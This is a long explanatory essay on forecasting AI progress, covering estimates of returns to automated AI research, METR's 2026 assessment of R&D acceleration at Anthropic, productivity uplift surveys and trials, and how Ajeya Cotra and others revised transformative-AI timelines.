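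If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research doubles this workforce. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the workforce is also twice as large, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the first doubling of research makes the workforce four times as large, so the second takes half as long as the first. If r is 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as large, so the second doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the first.

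The next table applies this to software efficiency itself, assuming that its first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling of efficiency | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

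Progress on fixed hardware therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. But r does not determine how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over. If that initial speedup is large enough, Cotra's argument would hold even with r below 1.

Davidson and Daniel Eth published a report in 2025 on whether automated AI research would cause such an acceleration. They assumed a ρ of 0, which Davidson later called probably a bit too high. On that assumption, Davidson considered the returns to software research comfortably high enough for the acceleration to occur.

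Epoch AI's more detailed estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which compared software progress with the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. These estimates are very uncertain. In one field the 90% range ran from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the range for language models was entirely above 1.

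Chan and colleagues used the average of these results to estimate how fast progress could accelerate. They assumed full automation, no other bottlenecks, and a first doubling of training efficiency that takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and the pace would be ten times today's after about 17 months. In their average, doubling the workforce multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. That seems high, because researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the rate and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take nearly two years.

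Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field had improved about threefold a year. Weighted by their shares of research spending, the inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. This estimate leaves out research done elsewhere, such as at universities, which OpenAI's staff also draw on. Inputs there have probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher.

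### The two objections together

All these estimates come from years in which experiment compute grew quickly along with the number of researchers. In an acceleration driven by software alone, only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill estimated that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute, which leaves labour responsible for about a third of the effect of growing inputs. They would therefore divide r by three even with a ρ of 0, where compute sets no ceiling. That lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6. Attributing half the effect to labour, as Davidson's formula does, would lower them to 0.6–0.95, and progress would fade in either case.

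This is the most serious difficulty for anyone who expects acceleration on fixed hardware, because it does not depend on substitution being hard. Chan and colleagues reach their 17 months by leaving it out. But correcting for it by dividing r by three assumes that the supply of useful experiments stays fixed. If more efficient algorithms let researchers run proportionally more useful experiments, as Davidson argued, both inputs grow together and there is no reason for the correction. The second objection therefore depends largely on the same question as the first, which is how well small experiments predict what will work in large models.

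Faults in the data could bias estimates of r in both directions. Counts of papers in one field miss ideas borrowed from another. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work in computer vision. Some apparent software progress may have been possible only because compute was growing, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

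The theory behind r may also fail when the number of researchers grows very fast. Economists developed it for economies in which that number grows by a few percent a year, but here it is applied to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the theory implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress immediately, but researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

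It is also unclear how to count improvements in ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little, so having more copies is not the same as having better researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately. In its model, better software raises the amount of research AI does per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it does not show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the acceleration.

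Ho and Whitfill think economists have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more informative. Someone could randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. A second kind of study would test whether improvements found in small training runs still help in large ones. The most useful tests would need a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

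### Why experts still disagree

Expert opinion is as divided as the estimates. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automated AI research for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways participants thought automation might proceed.

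In the first scenario, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to 10-fold, 100-fold and then 1,000-fold. The second begins the same way, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the next, so AI abilities level off early. This "fizzle" would occur if r were below 1. In the third, Amdahl's law applies, and a few tasks that AI cannot do keep overall progress at a manageable speed. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", research may go very fast, but it continually creates new kinds of work that only people can do.

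Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Nearly everyone agreed that an explosion was possible and that preparations should begin.

Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would bring the camps together soon, because each has a ready explanation for results that seem to favour the other. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could attribute this to limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, since it may lead to the automation of everything else, or coding may be unusually easy to specify and check, in which case AI is only approaching the hard part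 sooner.

This is made worse because the evidence may come late. Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering to running experiments, generating ideas, and setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two skills and expected that there might be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation. A compute shortage could stay hidden for just as long, since on Davidson's estimates it would hardly matter in the early stages.

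Some of the missing evidence exists inside AI companies. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a company's experiment compute goes to experiments designed mainly by people and how much to those designed mainly by AI, which would indicate how far its managers trust AI's judgement about what to test. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they split research spending between staff, experiments and running AI workers. Economists could then estimate r and σ without guessing at research compute from a single press report.

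## Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published some of the evidence that the earlier debate had lacked. It concerns three easily confused quantities: the amount of code AI writes, uplift (the factor by which AI assistance multiplies people's output), and acceleration (the factor by which overall AI progress speeds up). Cotra's argument depends on acceleration, but the amount of code is by far the easiest to measure.

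Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code and total code output rises fourfold. If half of that code is padding or unneeded tools, useful code has only doubled. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding still do the rest of their job at the old speed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, uses a standard economic formula that takes the increase in useful code (here 2) and raises it to the power of the share of time people spent coding (here 0.5). Researchers' productivity then rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Research also needs experiment compute, which AI assistance does not increase. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, a figure Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of research rises by a factor of 1.4^0.55, or about 20%.

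Redwood Research reached a similar view of the first step. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of acceleration. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

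METR's team had access from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computation, staffing and AI use, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

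METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. This kind of index has no natural unit, so whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points lower down depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. METR tried other assumptions and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

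The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the difference. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

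It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Claude Mythos, a larger model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, scored far above its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that someone looking only at public models could defend the view that Mythos was a one-time step in otherwise unchanged progress. The scores of unreleased models make this much harder to believe. dprkay (2026), a forum user, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. On that reading, the acceleration is real but smaller than the main estimate.

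Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure of their own. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's two estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, and they revised their forecasts largely because of this result.

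Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. The theoretical debate had left open whether bottlenecks would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would do so over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

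The assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up AI progress while people are still doing research, but much weaker evidence about AI doing research without them. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, and METR's account is mainly about AI helping researchers, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them, which is a large gain in engineering, although people still came up with the ideas.

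### Google DeepMind's faster releases

The evidence from Google DeepMind is weaker. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term refers here to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug later ones, and links it to the company's faster releases. But faster releases are poor evidence of faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

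A steady trend in an index of model ability would also be hard to interpret on its own. If AI writes most of a company's code but the company's models improve no faster than before, AI may have made no difference, or it may have kept progress from slowing as new ideas became harder to find.

### How much uplift a doubling requires

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

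AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed a range of 2 to 3, partly because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

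If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, as in Davidson's formula with a ρ of 0, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 was an uplift of 10, as if every researcher worked ten times as fast.

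Others have made the same conversion with very different results.

| Estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | 5 |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understood it | 8 |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, about 10 after several months |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | About 40 |

Anthropic's figure comes from its statement that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, at a time when staff reported an uplift of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that an uplift of 40 would make progress much more than twice as fast. Kwa's figure is the lowest mainly because his formula does not separately account for training compute or for ideas getting harder to find.

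Even if uplift were measured accurately, it would not be enough to determine how much of the work AI does. On the earlier calculations, an uplift of 10 could mean that AI has taken over 90% of researchers' work or only a little more than half, so full automation might be close or far off.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees how much AI helps them. The median answer was 4x in March 2026. In October, staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and the average for the most capable internal model was about 12x. Cotra noticed that this fits her estimate surprisingly well. METR treated it as very loose evidence, with good reason.

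METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in detail. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, mainly from the answers of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 45%.

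Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the model could not automate research, but based this mostly on its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation.

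METR (2026) also ran its own, larger survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. It distinguished speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more useful a person's work is with AI). For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly benefit the project. The median reported gain was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, across three versions of the value question.

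Those answers may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who like AI may have been more willing to take part. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their productivity in an earlier experiment.

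### Controlled trials

In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly decided for each task whether an experienced open-source developer could use AI. The 16 developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

However, the developers chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant described holding back large open-ended projects that were hard to define, as well as important or daunting tasks they feared having to do without AI. AI might have helped more with the work they held back. The participant also warned against citing the result even three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

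METR ran another trial covering late 2025, but such trials have become harder to run. According to Kwa, by 2026 developers so strongly preferred to work with AI that METR could not run a randomised trial to measure the uplift. The trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without AI take longer and longer relative to those done with it.

The 2025 result is therefore out of date as an estimate of uplift, but it is still a strong reason to distrust self-reports. It measured how long ordinary software tasks took with people in charge. Even an enormous speed-up in such a trial would not show whether AI can decide what to work on.

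### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to estimate uplift from the amount of code merged instead of self-reported productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers previously spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the formula from the opening example gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

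The result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers should spend less time coding as AI speeds it up, because other work limits their progress. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code at least 23 times as fast, and the hours this frees for other work keep uplift at about 2.75. If code substitutes very well, researchers should spend nearly all their time coding. They then need to code only about four times as fast, and uplift is about 3.1.

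AI probably helps less with critical code than with routine code. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2.5, with a range of 2.3 to 2.7.

The largest doubt is whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2023. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who used AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is 4.4-fold and uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also be producing code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa saw this at METR, where someone built a program just to display the dependencies between a project's tasks. Some people may also code more because AI has made it fun. Some of Kwa's colleagues gave these doubts more weight and disagreed with the conclusion.

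The basic estimate of 2.8 may also be too low. It would rise to 3.2 if AI made researchers' other work 1.3 times as productive. Code output was growing too, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

An uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast under Kwa's conversion. Overall progress is only about 1.3 times as fast under Cotra's, which assumes that algorithms contribute half of progress, and this is before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Both figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Anthropic added that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work and much less in research judgement. Counting code cannot measure that judgement, which full automation would still require.

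### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might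 already have crossed the threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic's wording did not confirm that AI had already doubled the company's pace, and Anthropic can meet the threshold on expected progress alone. The threshold also does not require AI to do all the research. In its review of the February report, METR had noted that AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis and greatly accelerate progress while people still set the direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking automation more directly by having companies publish how much of their AI research and development is done by AI.

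## How far the median dates moved, and why

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for TAI, the year by which she gave it a 50% chance of arriving, from about 2050 to about 2040. This was years before anyone could measure a speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic. Her first reason was the easier milestone, but she did not publish how many of the ten years each reason accounted for. Indirect evidence suggests that the easier milestone accounts for a few of them. It accounts for little of the further shift that came when forecasters replaced early estimates of AI progress with measurements.

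### Cotra's two forecasts

The 2020 figures below came from Bio Anchors and were close to what Cotra believed at the time. The 2022 figures are her personal judgement.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Year in which the chance reaches 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| Year in which the chance reaches 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| Year in which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
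| Year in which the chance reaches 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra used 2036 as a checkpoint because Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that TAI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which tripled the odds from 0.18 (15 to 85) to 0.54 (35 to 65). She expressed this change as a likelihood ratio of about 3. Under Bayes' rule, that implies that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Her probability for 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

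Cotra calculated the ratio from two probabilities she had already chosen, so it does not measure the evidence independently. It also combines observations, such as benchmark results, with changes of mind about what TAI requires, and a change of mind can move a forecast a long way without any news about AI.

Readers soon noticed oddities in the 2022 figures. The chance of TAI rises by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by just 1 point a year until 2050. Cotra thought such a drop might be reasonable because companies were quickly raising their training spending from a low base and could not keep doing so once a model cost tens of billions of dollars, so each later year would add less probability. A commenter agreed that spending growth would slow, but replied that the chance would slow so abruptly only if one were very sure of the date. The early years also looked odd, with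 a rise of only 5 points between 2026 and 2030 and then 20 points in six years. Cotra was tempted to move her 10% date to 2027 or 2028. She expected all these numbers to be volatile, so any precise division of the ten-year shift among its causes is doubtful.

### Her reasons

Cotra listed seven reasons for earlier dates, roughly in order of importance:

1. AI that automates most of AI research would be enough, so it need not do nearly everything a remote worker does.
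2. The first transformative models could manage without learning new skills efficiently, so training with quick feedback might produce them.
3. Scaling up a language model to roughly brain size deserved an anchor of its own, GPT-N.
4. Spending and research would respond to AI's success, partly because early AI systems can do some of the research.
5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale. Cotra had already given an 80% chance that scaled-up 2020 methods would eventually work, so two more years without hitting a wall raised her confidence only modestly.
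6. AI had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters expected.
7. Her figure for the FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 was too low by a factor of nearly ten.

The second and third reasons depend on the first, because short horizons became more plausible to Cotra once she no longer thought TAI required a model that could do every remote job. The full effect of the milestone therefore includes much of what these two reasons contributed. The fourth reason also involves AI doing AI research, but it would bring the date forward even if TAI still required such a model.

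The contributions of these reasons cannot simply be added up. Only the last comes with a number, a correction of nearly one OOM, which corresponds to almost two and a half years at the pace of the 2020 forecast. If each of the six more important reasons had moved the median at least as far, all seven together would have moved it by about 17 years or more. The reasons must overlap, or Cotra gave several of them only partial weight.

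Cotra also had reasons to expect later dates, but she considered them much weaker. The Chinchilla result implied that a model of a given size needs more data than she had assumed. Companies had also built fewer valuable products on language models than she expected. She had in mind personal assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. A commenter suggested that large companies were holding such products back for fear of a scandal, in which case their absence would be little evidence about the models.

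She also worried about her own biases. A big change of view would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to move too little. But most of her friends and colleagues already expected TAI soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have called them too early. She also spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI moved fast. It is not known how much of the ten-year shift came from these biases.

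### What the milestone could be worth in years

How far a lower training requirement brings the date forward depends on how fast effective compute grows. In Cotra's formula, shortening the effective horizon from about three hours to 32 seconds lowers the requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and shortening it to one second lowers it by 4. The table converts these reductions into years using Davidson's two estimates of growth from human investment alone, 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later.

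| Saving in training compute | Years saved at 0.7 OOMs a year | Years saved at 0.4 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 OOMs | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 OOMs | 5.7 | 10 |

The shorter horizon could bring the forecast date forward by roughly 4 to 10 years if the compute saving applied in full. A smaller model would save more compute. But a forecaster who is unsure about the horizon applies only part of the saving, and the effect on the median can be surprising.

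With Cotra's 2020 weights, and each anchor treated as a single number, moving all 15 percentage points from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one cuts the compute needed for that part of the distribution by seven OOMs. But the median falls only from the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to somewhere between that figure and the genome anchor's 3 × 10³³. This is at most one OOM, or two and a half years at Davidson's slower rate. If another 10 points move from the medium horizon to the short one, the median drops to between 10³¹ and 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a reduction of up to 3.5 OOMs. These shifts are illustrative and are not Cotra's own new weights. They show how the same argument could move one forecaster's median date by one year and another's by eight, depending on how firmly each believes it.

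### Ten years without an easier milestone

The Full Takeoff Model also gives a date ten years earlier than Bio Anchors, 2043 instead of 2053. Davidson used the same probability distribution for the training requirement, so none of the difference comes from an easier milestone.

Part of the shift comes from higher spending. In Bio Anchors, spending on the largest training run grows by 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion. In Davidson's model, it doubles about every three years until it reaches about 1% of world output, roughly $1 trillion, though AGI arrives before then in most simulations. The second cause is automation, since AI that does some of the research makes the rest happen sooner. The third is the computation available for running models after training. With enough of it, developers might automate all cognitive tasks sooner than the training requirement alone suggests.

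These ten years should not be added to Cotra's, because her fourth reason describes the same feedback from investment and automation, and she credited Davidson with the research behind it. Cotra's date of 2040 allows for both the feedback and the easier milestone, while Davidson's 2043 allows for the feedback but not the easier milestone. The three-year difference is only a weak hint of the milestone's effect, because Cotra had also corrected her hardware prices, and her date is a personal judgement while his is the output of a simulation.

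### Different medians for the same models

Published accounts differ slightly on the median date Bio Anchors predicted. Cotra recalled about 2050, *Biological Anchors*, an essay about her report, gives 2052, and Davidson's comparison uses 2053. A few years' difference hardly matters for such a wide distribution. According to the same essay, Bio Anchors gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

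More importantly, Bio Anchors estimates only when somebody can afford the training run, whereas personal forecasts such as Cotra's 2022 figures are about when the AI exists. Someone who accepts every number in the model might therefore reasonably add a year or two to its dates.

The Full Takeoff Model's median of 2043 accounts for uncertainty about the inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, instead reports 2040, the model's prediction with the settings Davidson chose. A single run with best-guess inputs can differ from the median of thousands of runs because changing an input in one direction can delay AGI by far more than an equal change in the other direction brings it forward.

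The post gives 2034 for Epoch AI's GATE with its median parameters. Like Bio Anchors, GATE bases its training requirement on a comparison with the brain, so an easier milestone does not explain its much earlier date either. But Epoch AI built GATE in 2025, when forecasters knew far more about how quickly AI was improving.

### What later data changed

In his 2026 review of Bio Anchors on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found that the largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Epoch AI likewise estimates that efficiency triples each year, with a range of 2 to 6 times. Over five years, tripling multiplies efficiency by 243, while growth of 30% a year multiplies it by less than 4.

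Cotra's caution explains only part of the error. The image-recognition study she started from implies a gain of 68% a year, which would also have been far too low. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements there, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. Davidson kept Cotra's slow rate in his own model but warned that a faster one would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

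Most of the other inputs were about right. Cotra expected FLOP per dollar to grow by about 32% a year, and Epoch AI measured 35%. Astral Codex Ten judged her spending forecast close too. Neither she nor Davidson allowed for companies training each model for longer, which Epoch AI found was adding about 40% a year to training compute.

By Alexander's figures, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year (0.56 OOMs), but it grew 10.7-fold (1.03 OOMs). GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is 12 OOMs higher. Starting from 2020, effective compute would reach that requirement in about 2042 at the expected rate and about 2032 at the actual rate, so the forecast moves ten years earlier with no change in the requirement.

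The faster rate also means that choosing an easier milestone changes the date less. Needing 2.5 to 4 fewer OOMs might have moved the date 4 to 10 years earlier at Davidson's rates, but it moves the date only about 2.4 to 3.9 years earlier when effective compute grows by 1.03 OOMs a year. Choosing the wrong milestone therefore causes a smaller error in the forecast date.

Alexander reports that the Full Takeoff Model gave a date of 2030 when John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* similarly puts the updated result in the late 2020s or early 2030s. One rerun from early 2025 shows how much of the change came from faster growth and how much from a lower training requirement.

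| Settings in the Full Takeoff Model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The endpoint in this table is still AI that can automate the whole economy, but the compute requirement is lower because it is extrapolated from the best models of late 2024. The author guessed that these models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that they represented about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model has a gap of about 6 orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Placing the 2024 models on that scale puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶.

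This second change is much less well supported than the first. Past growth in compute is documented, but the author conceded that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. A conservative scenario, with 1% automation, a wider gap and slower growth, gave 2035, which is still five years earlier than the original date. An aggressive scenario gave 2026.

Alexander also argued that the choice of anchors had mattered little. He found that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. This is true when a forecaster removes anchors from both ends, but shifting weight towards one end, as Cotra did in 2022, can still move the forecast. The short and long horizons are seven OOMs apart, or about seven years at the measured rate of growth.

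The review also repeats a criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that Bio Anchors was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander noted that Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. One forecaster recalled that when Cotra's spreadsheet was new, changing each input to a value that seemed more accurate already gave a median of about 2030. If informed people can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet, the median depends largely on who chose the inputs.

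### When only the milestone moves

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate AI research in 2035 and to transform the economy in 2041. If an interviewer asks about transformative AI one year and automated AI research the next, the forecaster will answer 2041 and then 2035. A chart of "AI timelines" would show the date moving six years earlier, although the forecaster's beliefs had not changed. Even if the forecaster had added three years to both dates between the interviews, the chart would show the date moving three years earlier.

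This problem affects Cotra's own change from 2050 to 2040 only slightly, because she was still forecasting TAI and had changed her mind about which abilities would be enough to cause it. But she also described the change as a lower bar for TAI. If the 2040 date marks when AI automates research, it leaves out the time between then and the transformation, and the two dates aren't comparable for someone who expects that time to be long.

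Loose terms make the problem worse. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the idea of AGI became "more and more watered down" as it became more mainstream. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a single 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. That 69-year gap is far more than any forecaster discussed here has moved their date, though some of it probably comes from how the questions were phrased.

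Forecasters can avoid much of this by agreeing on the event first. In *AI Timelines*, a written exchange from 2023, Cotra debated Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. The moderator, habryka, began with two fairly precise questions to prevent misunderstandings. In answer to one, all three estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to automate 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time.

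| Forecaster | Median wait from 2023 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

This was a broad bar, close to the "virtual human" Cotra had pictured in 2020 and well above automated AI research. Since all three answered the same question, the 36 years between Kokotajlo and Erdil reflect a real disagreement about AI. But the difference between the 2040 Cotra gave in 2022 and her later 2036 does not show that she moved by four years, because the 2040 date was for TAI.

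In early 2025 the three revisited the exchange. Erdil now expected full automation of remote jobs to take 30 years instead of 40, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than he expected. Kokotajlo kept a median of 2027 for AGI. Cotra's dates had moved substantially earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. In 2023 she had helped fund new tests of such tasks and thought they would remain useful for two or three years, but agents seemed on course to master them in a year or a year and a half. She had, however, again overestimated how useful AI would be to non-programmers. She had expected that an agent good enough for her to use for booking flights and restaurants would come before agents that could do an hour of programming.

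## How forecasters now define and date automated AI research

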